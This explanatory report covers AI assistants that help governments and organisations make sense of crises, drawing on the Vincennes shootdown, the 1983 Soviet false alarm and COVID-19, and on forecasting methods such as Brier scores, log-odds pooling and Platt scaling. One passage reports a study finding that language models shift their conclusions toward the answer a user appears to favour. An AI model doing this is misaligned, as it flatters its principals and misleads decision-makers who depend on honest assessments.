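# AI assistants that help decision-makers understand fast-changing situations and avoid catastrophic decisions

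## What these assistants are and which mistakes they are meant to prevent

An epistemic assistant is an AI system designed to help people form accurate beliefs about a situation, how it is likely to develop, and their options. A health minister might use one to estimate how far a new virus has already spread, or a naval commander might use one to check whether an approaching aircraft really is a fighter. They would still make the decisions themselves. The most important users for this report are governments, AI companies and other organizations whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe.

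Developers usually build such an assistant around a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to summarise documents, answer questions and draft reports. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, runs its searches, repeats a question several times and checks the answers. A model becomes an agent when the scaffold lets it take a series of actions, choosing each one based on the last. An epistemic assistant can be an agent, since it may spend an hour searching databases unsupervised, but it only gathers and analyses information and does not carry out decisions such as firing a missile or closing a border.

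Comes (2026), in *Sensemaking AI*, describes the opposite extreme, an "optimisation cascade", in which AI systems collect the data, analyse it, pick an option and carry it out with no person in between. Comes objects that this assumes a fixed goal, while people in a crisis are still working out what the problem is and what they want. They do this through sense-making, which means turning scattered and conflicting reports into an account of the situation that can guide action. Comes also warns that a system that filters and orders information steers what people notice, which blurs the line between informing a decision and making it. This applies to assistants too. For example, an assistant that leaves out the one report that would have changed a commander's mind has more or less made the decision.

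Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published the two essays that set out the idea. In the earlier one, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden separated two kinds of work: making AI systems better at finding out what is true, and getting people to trust the results neither too much nor too little. He also wanted AI's ability to understand and predict the world to improve relative to its ability to build new technology. New technology can usually be tested quickly, whereas forecasting and strategy draw on messy evidence from many fields and are more exposed to political bias. Finnveden singled out governments and the leading AI companies as users, partly on the argument that most catastrophic risk comes from avoidable errors.

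Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025) that high-quality assistants could "prevent catastrophic decisions by helping us make sense of rapidly evolving situations". They classed these assistants as epistemic applications, alongside AI forecasting and automated fact-checking, and separately from tools for negotiation or for countering particular dangers such as engineered viruses. Their essay spends only one line on the assistants, but two of its other suggestions add some detail. One is a collection of documented mistakes that developers could use to train systems that help people avoid big errors. The other is a knowledge base that updates its conclusions when new information affects them and flags where a strategy may need rethinking.

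### From noticing to revising

In a fast-moving situation, a decision-maker has to notice that something has happened, interpret it, project where it is heading, compare the options, decide, and then revise the decision as new facts arrive. The first three steps correspond to the three levels of situational awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995: perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what is likely to happen next. For example, a driver sees brake lights, realises that the traffic is stopping, and foresees a collision. Endsley treated the decision as separate from these levels, because a person can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly.

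The chain also loops back from deciding to interpreting because, as Comes points out, people's goals change as their understanding does. Early errors carry forward, since even a careful comparison of options doesn't help someone who is responding to the wrong event. The three cases below make different steps in the chain difficult.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used data tapes from the ship's Aegis, a highly advanced radar and weapons system, to reconstruct the seven minutes of the flight in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into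 the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

The crew gave the captain two pieces of false information. The first was that the aircraft was an F-14. It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. A crew member queried its transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity code, and then left the query window fixed on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The window probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground. Someone reported "F-14" over the ship's internal voice network and nearly everyone accepted it, although the main computer system held only a civilian code for the aircraft throughout.

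The second false belief was that the aircraft was descending. A crew member kept reporting this in the last minute, and was shouting it by the end. The tapes show that the aircraft was climbing steadily and had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console, but he did not check it and passed the report on as fact. Navy medical staff suggested that the reports might be explained by "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced they are under attack can reject data that do not fit.

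So the instruments were correct but the crew misperceived what they showed, which puts the failure at Endsley's first level. An assistant that could follow both the voice network and the radar data could have flagged within seconds that the spoken altitude contradicted the recorded one. It could also have matched the take-off to a timetable. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), reports that a sailor looked for the flight in the schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the two airports kept different time zones and the plane was 27 minutes late. An assistant linked to other ships could have collected dissenting views. The captain of the frigate Sides had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, but kept quiet because he assumed that the Vincennes had the better picture. Some improvements did not require AI. The large screens in front of the captain could not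 show altitude as it changed, and the investigators recommended fixing that.

No assistant could have lengthened the time available. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide, and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the order to fire. Software could not have read the pilot's intentions or made him answer the radio either. Its help would also have come late, after the Vincennes had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders, as Cox recounts.

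The senior officers in the US Department of Defense inquiry disagreed about whether the right altitude would have changed the outcome. Crist thought the last false report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because a climbing aircraft at that range could still have attacked. Fogarty wrote that the captain might have held fire if he had relied on the ship's computer system alone. Crowe's argument is sound for altitude alone, but it is weaker when altitude is considered with the civilian code and the timetable. An assistant's purpose would be to combine such evidence.

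According to Cox, the word "descending" was accurate but described another aircraft. The computer had given the airliner's first track number to a distant US Navy jet, and the captain asked about the old number. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks over the data link between ships. If Cox is right, an assistant would have had to work out which aircraft each speaker meant before it could catch the error.

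### The Soviet missile alarm, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites appeared to detect missiles rising from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer reported five launches and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The difficulty was comprehension, because Petrov could see the alarm but had to judge what it meant.

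He reported it as false. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the reasons. The visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. A surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, and a real one would have involved more than a handful of missiles. The system was also still new and known to produce false alarms. A commission later found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

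Part of an assistant's job is to reason from a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable cases. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning system falsely reports a small attack on one night in a thousand, and that a real attack of that size happens on one night in a million. Over a million nights, there would be about a thousand false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 0.1%. An assistant could have done this calculation for Petrov instantly and shown it alongside the report from the radar operators, who had seen nothing. By his own later account, he put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50.

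But the calculation needs a trustworthy false-alarm rate, and the satellite system had formally entered service only nine months before. That night the automated system gave a wrong assessment with high confidence, and a person with outside knowledge doubted it. An assistant reading the same satellite data would have inherited the same fault. A second opinion from a machine is useful only if it draws on different evidence from the first.

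The popular account, in which Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, probably overstates the danger. The BBC described Soviet retaliation as almost certain had he passed the warning up, but Podvig finds that the alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically. Soviet procedure then required positive confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before any launch order. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command that opened the channels for such an order. Podvig's account is better documented than the BBC's, and it gives much of the credit to this procedure, which allowed time to discover that a warning was false.

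### COVID-19, early 2020

Software helped detect COVID-19 quickly, according to the timeline in the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021). On 30 December 2019, the Wuhan health authorities sent hospitals a notice about an unexplained pneumonia. By the next day, a machine translation of a Chinese news story about it had appeared on ProMED, a website for outbreak alerts, and a system that scans open sources had picked it up and alerted the World Health Organization. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, but most governments did little until March.

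One reason was a failure to project growth. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not conceive how quickly small numbers would become very large ones. In mid-March 2020 the United Kingdom had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. If we assume for illustration that cases double every three days, 590 become about 600,000 in a month. The deaths also implied far more infections than the reported cases. If one infected person in a hundred dies, about three weeks after infection, ten deaths imply a thousand infections three weeks earlier. After seven doublings, those would have become 128,000.

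An assistant could have run these sums every morning from January, using ranges instead of single figures, and shown ministers which assumptions mattered most. It could not have supplied the missing measurements. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that limited testing and poor surveillance hid the spread, and that misleading assurances from the health department made matters worse. An assistant would have repeated those assurances if it had taken them at face value.

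Better projections might not have been enough. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement of November 2025, inquiry chair Heather Hallett notes that all four UK governments knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. She still called February 2020 "a lost month", as the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response had done for the world as a whole. The Panel traces the delay to a later step, comparing options, because "wait and see" looked less burdensome than acting while the severity of the disease was uncertain.

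An assistant could have challenged that by estimating how many deaths a delay would cause. According to modelling that Hallett cites, a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Nobody had that figure in March 2020, but a rough estimate with wide margins was possible. Ministers might not have acted on it, and no forecast can settle how much disruption a government should accept to avoid a disaster that may not come.

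### Judging a probability

Petrov and the British ministers could both have benefited from a probability given by a source whose earlier probabilities had proved reliable. A single forecast rarely shows whether a forecaster is reliable. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, they may have judged badly, or the 80% may have been right and this was the one time in five when the event doesn't happen. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together.

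One thing they look for is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten happens. The commonest overall measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For one question with a yes-or-no outcome it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets exactly 0.25.

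Because the error is squared, forecasters have a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Calibration alone is not much use to a decision-maker. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster sorts the same days into two equal groups and correctly gives a 10% chance of rain for one and 50% for the other. This forecaster is also calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.17, entirely because the forecasts separate days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

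## Working out what is happening now

People need to work out what is happening now before they can estimate how likely different outcomes are. In a crisis, they have to do this from reports that are late, incomplete and contradictory. Doing it with publicly available material, such as news stories, company filings and satellite pictures, is called open-source intelligence. It takes a lot of skilled work, so state agencies and large organisations usually know more than everyone else.

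Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes automating this work with a system that has three main parts. A database holds facts about organisations and people, along with earlier inferences about them. An analysis engine takes a news story, relates it to the database and makes new inferences. A summariser picks out the most important points and lets the user ask follow-up questions. A reader could click on news of a minister's resignation and get about a page on the likely motives and what the resignation suggests about matters outsiders can't see. Forethought would start with a single field, such as geopolitics, and recruit experts in it to advise.

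The sketch does not specify how the engine should choose between explanations. Intelligence analysts already have a procedure for that, analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer set out in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An assistant could combine the engine with this procedure.

### From reports to explanations

In March 2026, about two weeks into the war between the United States and Iran, news reports suggested that the American vice president, JD Vance, had opposed it. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, describes how a group of forecasters considered who had given the story to the press.

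An assistant should first collect the reports and record each one's original source, when the event happened and when the report was published. It should then merge duplicates. Software easily spots two articles that share most of their wording, but it has more trouble with two that use different words and rest on a phone call with the same official. For example, Time ran a story on 10 March and Politico ran one on 13 March. Until the assistant knows who briefed each reporter, it should treat the two stories as possible duplicates.

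Next, the assistant lists rival explanations. Sempere's forecasters considered whether Vance's own team leaked the story to distance him from the war or his rivals leaked it to make him look disloyal. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises asking a group of analysts with different perspectives for explanations, because people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. If nobody lists the true explanation, no later step can recover it. A language model can help because asking it for ten more explanations takes little effort. It might add, for example, that an aide simply talked too freely.

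The assistant then weighs each piece of evidence against each explanation in a matrix. For the Vance story it might look like this:

| Evidence | Vance's team leaked it | His rivals leaked it | An aide talked too freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outlets report that he opposed the war | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Asked about the reports, he did not deny them | Fits | Fits less well | Fits |
| Who contacted the reporters first | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

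The report in the top row fits every explanation, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them, however many outlets repeat it. Heuer wanted analysts to concentrate on evidence that makes an explanation less likely, because a true report can fit several explanations at once. Under the usual scoring rule, the explanation with the least evidence against it therefore ranks first.

Counting conflicts is crude, though, because evidence that fits an explanation slightly badly counts as much as evidence that flatly contradicts it. Probabilities capture this difference better. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Vance would decline to deny the reports 80% of the time if his team had leaked them and 40% of the time if his rivals had. His answer then doubles the odds that the leak came from his team rather than his rivals, whatever those odds were before. Sempere's forecasters thought his team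 was the most likely source but kept the other explanation open. That seems right, because the only evidence in the table that favors one explanation over the other does so weakly.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't favor one explanation over another. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves evidence and records in a matrix how each piece bears on rival claims. In one example, an analyst wrote two opposing five-year judgments about American dependence on China for magnets. Neither had much support, and much of the evidence described problems common to both, such as limited US magnet production. Reading the matrix alongside the sources didn't settle the question, but it showed the analyst what to look for next. The answer depended on how fast the United States and its allies could expand processing and manufacturing.

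The assistant should also state what is unknown, next to the number it affects. Sentinel's late-June roundup, *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026), reported 1,274 confirmed cases and 360 deaths in an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and added that these were very likely undercounts because testing was centralised and needed special equipment. The assistant should state its assumptions in the same way. In his closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer singles out assumptions about what another country sees as its national interest, and tells analysts to ask whether different assumptions would change the conclusion.

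Finally, the assistant revises its account as reports arrive. Heuer's procedure ends with a list of future events that would show the situation was taking a different course. For example, the number of Chinese military aircraft flying near Taiwan fell sharply in early March 2026, but large flights had resumed by the middle of the month. An assistant that had stored an explanation for the lull would need to recheck that explanation and every conclusion that depended on it, so it must keep a link from each conclusion to the reports behind it.

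### How much one alarm is worth

When the event is rare, even a good alarm is usually false. Suppose a system watches for a dangerous outbreak that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting in a given district in a given week. It detects 95% of real outbreaks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the weeks without one. Over a million district-weeks there will be 100 real outbreaks, and the system will catch 95 of them. It will also give 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 weeks. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

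95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The alarm is still informative, because it makes an outbreak about 94 times more likely than before, but the starting probability was very low. Someone with good reason to start at 1 in 100 would get about 49% from the same alarm, so an assistant should show its base rate and let the user change it.

Suppose a second system has the same error rates but uses entirely separate instruments. It will also give an alarm for about 90 of the 95 real outbreaks, but for only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. If both systems give an alarm, the chance of a real outbreak rises to 90 / (90 + 100), or about 47%. A third independent alarm would raise it to about 99%.

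If the second report only repeats the first, it will appear whether the first was right or wrong. All 95 real alarms and all 9,999 false ones will then have a second report, so the probability that an alarm is real stays at 0.9%. An assistant that treats the copy as independent confirmation will tell a minister that the probability is 47%, about fifty times too high.

Many pairs of sources lie somewhere between copying and independence. Two laboratories might test the same contaminated sample, or two satellites might misread the same sunlight. What matters is how often the second source gives a false alarm when the first already has:

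| Chance that the second source repeats a false alarm | Probability of a real outbreak after both alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 47% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% (a copy) | 0.9% |

Even a modest overlap in sources removes most of the value of a second alarm. An assistant should therefore trace each report to the person or instrument that made the original observation, and count origins instead of reports. Five newspapers that cite the same ministry count as one origin. When the assistant can't find a report's origin, it should assume some overlap with the other reports and say so.

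Silence from an independent source is also evidence. If the second system was working and gave no alarm, the chance of an outbreak falls from 0.9% to about 0.05%. Petrov had evidence of this kind during the Soviet alarm of 1983, when radar operators saw nothing. Assistants that only collect reports will miss such evidence, so they also need a list of the people and systems that would have detected a real event.

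The same caution applies to agreement between AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a weekly dashboard on which several models estimate the chances of catastrophes. Each model does its own web searches, but if they all find the same news agency story, their agreement is weak evidence that the story is true. The institute has each model submit the key sources it relied on, which makes it possible to check for overlap.

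### Sentinel

Sentinel, the group behind the Vance and Ebola assessments above, watches for early signs of global catastrophe. Its two leaders, rai and NunoSempere, reported a budget of about $300,000 a year and five part-time forecasters in their 2025 post *Sentinel*. The group looks for any event that could kill more than a million people, or a precursor of one, according to *Eye of Sauron*, NunoSempere's notes to its monitoring software.

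Sentinel's software collects items from Google News, a Chinese military news site, Wikipedia's current events page, White House announcements and many other places. In an earlier funding memo, Sentinel put the volume at around two million items a week. Language models filter the items, and the software groups similar ones. Staff then review the remaining items by hand, and the forecasters discuss them, attach probabilities and publish a weekly summary. Sentinel also has a tool that lets people query the Twitter accounts it follows.

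Cost explains part of this arrangement. The group wanted to follow about 100,000 Reddit forums. A shallow scan cost about 50 cents per forum, so one pass would cost about $50,000, but the group was spending only about $500 a month on AI models. It found that a cheaper model could make the first pass, with expensive models only refining the results. However, nobody sees what the cheaper model rejects. A team could estimate how much it misses by having a person read a random sample of the rejected items each week.

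Combining the forecasters' estimates into one figure can hide disagreement. Sentinel told a reader that its headline figure is the geometric mean of the individual estimates, with the lowest and highest given alongside. For two forecasters, this means multiplying their estimates and taking the square root, so 1% and 25% combine to 5%, while an ordinary average would give 13%. In June the group put the chance that Ukraine would control all of Crimea by the end of 2026 at 14%, with a range from 3% to 75%. Someone who saw only the 14% would not have known that one forecaster thought the event likely. One reader called the range "utterly insane" and argued that Russia supplied its southern front mainly by another route. The body of the same issue gave 15%, with a range from 5% to 75%, a mismatch that an automatic check could have caught.

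Sentinel's record is hard to judge. In November 2025 it reported a Brier score of 0.1777, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. But rai and NunoSempere themselves say it is unclear what to compare the score with, since they do not select questions for difficulty. A few individual forecasts can be compared with events. Sentinel gave John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, a 90% chance of conviction, and he later pleaded guilty. It gave a 66% chance that the New York politician Alex Bores would lose a primary election, and he lost. In March 2026 it gave a 61% chance that shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would return to at least 75% of its pre-war level before May, but the busiest day of the war up to late June reached only a little over half the pre-war level.

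None of this measures how well Sentinel notices serious events, because a Brier score covers only the questions that the forecasters thought to ask. Measuring that would require a list of serious events compiled by someone outside the group, and a record of how many Sentinel flagged, how early it flagged them, and how many of its other warnings were not followed by a serious event.

### Warning systems

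Warning of natural hazards is an easier task. *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (Shaik, Demil and Oussalah, 2025) describes several systems that do this, including the Global Flood Awareness System, which combines weather and river models, satellite data, ground observations and machine learning to produce daily forecasts up to 30 days ahead. The task is easier because a rain gauge and a satellite are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and floods are common enough for developers to learn where their forecasts go wrong.

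Wars and new diseases offer fewer such advantages, and a warning may depend on what a few people choose to report. The first COVID-19 alert to reach the World Health Organization was fast and correct, but it relied on a single notice from the Wuhan health authorities, no matter how many websites carried that notice.

Shaik and colleagues suggest using language software to scan news, social media and scientific reports for the INFORM Risk Index, which rates the risk of humanitarian crises from 80 indicators. This would make the index quicker to react, but it would also let in unreliable reports. The Pacific Disaster Center already has a tool, AI Hazard Finder, that finds and sorts hazard reports for its warning platform. The center's *AI for Humanity* says the tool is faster and more accurate than was possible before. This is the center's own claim, so a government considering the tool should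 ask how many hazards it missed.

Some organisations keep AI monitoring separate from work that people have checked. Global Trade Alert, which tracks government trade policies, had AI agents follow the Hormuz crisis in 2026 and described the result as "better than headlines, less than intelligence". In its regular databases, a trained analyst verifies every entry. Readers can therefore tell which information has been verified, and an AI assistant could make the same distinction by marking which facts a person has checked.

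### How the account goes wrong

Assistants that rely on public sources are limited by what people keep private. Forethought says that the most valuable situations to analyse are often those where people hide the most, and that automated analysis will give them more reason to choose carefully what they reveal, even if nobody plants false reports. Its best guess is that such tools would still do more good than harm, though it is not confident of this. Private information may be missing when a matrix comparing evidence with possible explanations contains nothing that favours one explanation over another, or when all the evidence that does so comes from people with a stake in the answer. The assistant should then say that it can't tell, and name the missing fact and who is likely to have it.

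Stale reports are easier to catch. On Wednesday 24 June 2026, more than 60 ships passed through the Strait of Hormuz, by far the most since the war began. Iran then fired on a ship, and traffic fell again. A shipping company that asked an assistant later that week and got Wednesday's figure might have concluded that the strait was reopening. Sentinel had guarded against this by asking about a seven-day average, which one busy day could not move far. Warning signs include a long gap between the event and the answer, and a figure that stays exactly the same through several updates while the situation is changing.

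Overconfident explanations are harder to notice because they read well. Forethought says that plausible theories are easy to generate, but that it is hard to know which one is correct. It also imagines a tool that settles disputes by giving, for example, a 23% chance that a foreign state carried out a hack and a 77% chance that an insider did. Those figures risk overconfidence because they add up to 100%, which leaves no room for an explanation that neither side has proposed. Few public disputes also have evidence good enough to distinguish 23% from 30%.

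A model may also move towards the answer its user seems to want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compares the conclusions of fourteen leading models under neutral conditions and under pressure towards a particular answer. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed. An organisation that picks its assistant by accuracy alone could end up with one that shifts its conclusions towards the director's opinion. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, but the test is easy to repeat on a newer one. A user can give it the same evidence three times, once neutrally, once with a hint that a reported attack is real and once with a hint that it is a false alarm, and check whether the conclusion changes.

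*Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models find hypotheses, includes a premortem, which may help. The model assumes its leading explanation is wrong and works backwards to find what it misread or overlooked. A track record is the more lasting remedy. Forethought suggests building one by turning explanations into predictions that someone can check, starting where the truth comes out eventually, such as company behaviour around earnings announcements.

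Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many false alarms that they stop checking them properly. In the outbreak example there are about 105 false alarms for every real one, so an official who ignores them all will be right 99% of the time. Requiring two independent alarms before alerting anyone would cut the false ones from 9,999 to about 100, but missed outbreaks would rise from 5 in 100 to about 10. For a disease that spreads quickly, a sensible compromise is to have the assistant investigate every alarm and call a person only when a second source supports it or the assistant can't find a harmless explanation.

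Early signs of fatigue appear in the records of how people handle alerts. Sentinel's software has a key that marks a whole page of items as processed. Using it is reasonable with so much to read, but a team using it more and more often would be a concern. Managers can also slip a few old alerts that proved real into the queue and count how many their staff catch. Giving each alert level a fixed meaning helps too. When a reader asked about the colour code on one of its roundups, Sentinel replied that the codes were "a bit undefined". If each colour stood for a stated probability, readers could check later whether yellow weeks were more dangerous than green ones.

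## Forecasting what happens next

A yellow alert can stand for a stated probability only if the assistant has a sound way to estimate that probability. Suppose that in late June 2026, just after Iran fired on a ship, a transport minister asks an assistant whether the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz will get worse. Nobody could later score the answer for accuracy, because people would disagree about what "worse" meant.

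The assistant therefore starts by replacing the question with several whose answers can be checked later. Will the seven-day average of ships passing through the strait be below 20 on 31 July? Will an attack sink a commercial ship there before 1 August? Will either government announce by then that the ceasefire is over? Each question needs a deadline, a named source for the answer, and rules for awkward cases, such as a ship that is hit in July and sinks in August. The minister should then check that the questions cover what the department cares about. If its main concern is the price of fuel, all three answers could be reassuring even as the price rose.

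Even specialists find it hard to word forecasting questions clearly. Metaculus, a website where people and automated forecasters ("bots") compete, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for bots, at least one of them because an ambiguity prevented a clear answer.

### Base rates and research

To answer the question about a sinking, the assistant first looks for a base rate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that attackers sank a ship in 2 of 40 comparable months of uneasy ceasefire (5%) and in 6 of 30 months of open fighting (20%). Choosing between these two groups of months, or deciding how to weight them, can affect the forecast more than all the later arithmetic, so the assistant should show the minister both.

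Good forecasters also lean towards expecting things to stay as they are. Metaculus runs its own bots on a prompt of about 30 lines. The model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before it gives a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. In the spring tournament, the answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions was "no".

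The next step is research. A single search mostly returns recent headlines. In agentic search, the model reads the results, works out what is missing and searches again. For the strait, it might read about the latest attack, then look for changes in insurance rates, then check whether naval escorts have resumed. An advantage of these systems is that they can keep working through tedious material. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes an agent from the forecasting company Preseen that read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He works with Preseen, but other developers describe similar methods. He also notes that agents can't always open web pages that people can read, so an assistant should list the pages it failed to load.

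### Combining several forecasts

The assistant then forecasts the same question several times, preferably with different models, because separate attempts make different mistakes. Suppose three attempts give 2%, 5% and 10%. One way to combine them is to take the median, 5%. Another is to average them in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

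logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The three forecasts become −3.89, −2.94 and −2.20, which average −3.01. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Averaging the forecasts in log-odds gives about 4.7%, while an ordinary average gives 5.7%. An ordinary average treats the step from 1% to 2% like the step from 50% to 51%, although the first doubles the risk and the second hardly changes it. In log-odds, the first step is much larger than the second.

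Averaging forecasts in log-odds also ensures that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Sentinel's method, the geometric mean of the probabilities, can give a lower total. If two forecasters give an event 90% and 99%, the geometric mean is 94.4%. The geometric mean of their chances that it won't happen, 10% and 1%, is 3.2%, so the two results add up to only 97.6%. Averaging in log-odds gives 96.8% and 3.2%.

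Averaging log-odds lets one extreme forecast dominate the result. If the attempt that gave 2% had given 0.01% instead, the combined figure would have dropped to 0.8%, while the median would have stayed at 5%. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions.

Some systems have another model examine the disagreement before settling on a figure. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which a "supervisor" model reconciles the forecasts of several agents. This can help when the disagreement is about a fact. If one agent's forecast is based on the false claim that a ship has sunk, a supervisor that checks the claim can discard that forecast, whereas an average would still include it.

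### Recalibrating and capping

Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, as Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, points out. If a system's 80% forecasts come true 89% of the time, its developers can correct for that. The usual method is Platt scaling:

p′ = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Developers choose the values of a and b that best fit past questions with known outcomes. A value of a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 moves them closer to it. The term b shifts every forecast towards "yes" or "no", which helps if a system's forecasts for dramatic events tend to be too high. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 50% doesn't change, but a forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 4^1.5 = 8 to 1, or about 89%.

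The same setting turns the minister's 4.7% into 1.1%. That is a big change for someone deciding whether to pay for naval escorts, and the developers may have fitted the adjustment to questions about elections and share prices. An assistant should therefore show the figure before and after recalibration, along with the kinds of questions used to fit the adjustment.

Developers often add a cap as well, so that no forecast goes below, say, 1% or above 99%. The reason lies in how tournaments keep score. Metaculus compares two forecasters, A and B, on a question with

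100 × ln(p_A / p_B)

where each p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose a bot gives the sinking 1% and a person gives it 10%. If no ship sinks, the bot gains 100 × ln(0.99 / 0.90), or about 9.5 points. If a ship does sink, the bot loses 230. Going down to 0.1% would win the bot less than one extra point when it was right and cost it another 230 when it was wrong, so that only pays if the true chance is below about 0.4%.

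Capping how extreme a forecast can be also guards against blunders, because bots sometimes mistake an open question for one that events have already settled and answer with near certainty. But a cap at 1% hides the difference between a risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000, which matters a great deal for rare catastrophes.

### Explaining the result

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes trying a forecasting agent from the company FutureSearch. He wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project would end respiratory infections such as the common cold, so he asked the agent for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. The full run took five minutes, cost $8, and produced an estimate of 7% with 212 sources cited.

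Its explanation listed conditions that all had to hold. Scientists would have to overcome more than 200 viruses, products would have to pass trials in time, and people would have to use them for a mild illness. Someone would also have to measure the fall in colds, which the United States does not routinely count across the population. A reader can dispute any of these conditions, which is much easier than disputing "7%" alone. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5–10%, depending on how she interpreted the ambiguous wording. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know before 2040.

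For the strait, a useful explanation would give the base rate, the evidence that moved the forecast away from it, and the events that would change it again. De Neufville argues that decision-makers find the probability of one outcome hard to use unless they also know what would make it more or less likely. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, worries that a minister who receives only the number misses much of the value of forecasting, which comes from experts and decision-makers thinking the problem through together.

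### Which steps help

The best evidence on the value of each step comes from Metaculus (2026), a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources. For most of the first year of its bot tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots running on one of the most capable models could finish in the top five. By autumn 2025 nearly everyone used such a model, and scaffolding began to determine which bots did best. The five best bots with scaffolds beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points per question. The leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month without any scaffold, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is equivalent to about nine months of model progress, with a range from under six months to about twelve.

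Later tournaments support the trend. The best of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. By November 2026, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

| Step | Evidence in the synthesis |
|---|---|
| Agentic search | Beat a single search in tests of Bridgewater's system; removing search altogether made the Brier score 3.6 times worse |
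| Several research sources | Prize winners averaged 1.75, other entrants 1.00 |
| Combining forecasts | 86% of winners did it |
| Platt scaling | Improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones |
| Calculating base rates carefully | 40% of the top 15 winners did it, 7% of the lower half |
| Capping | 47% of the top 15 winners did it, 29% of the lower half |

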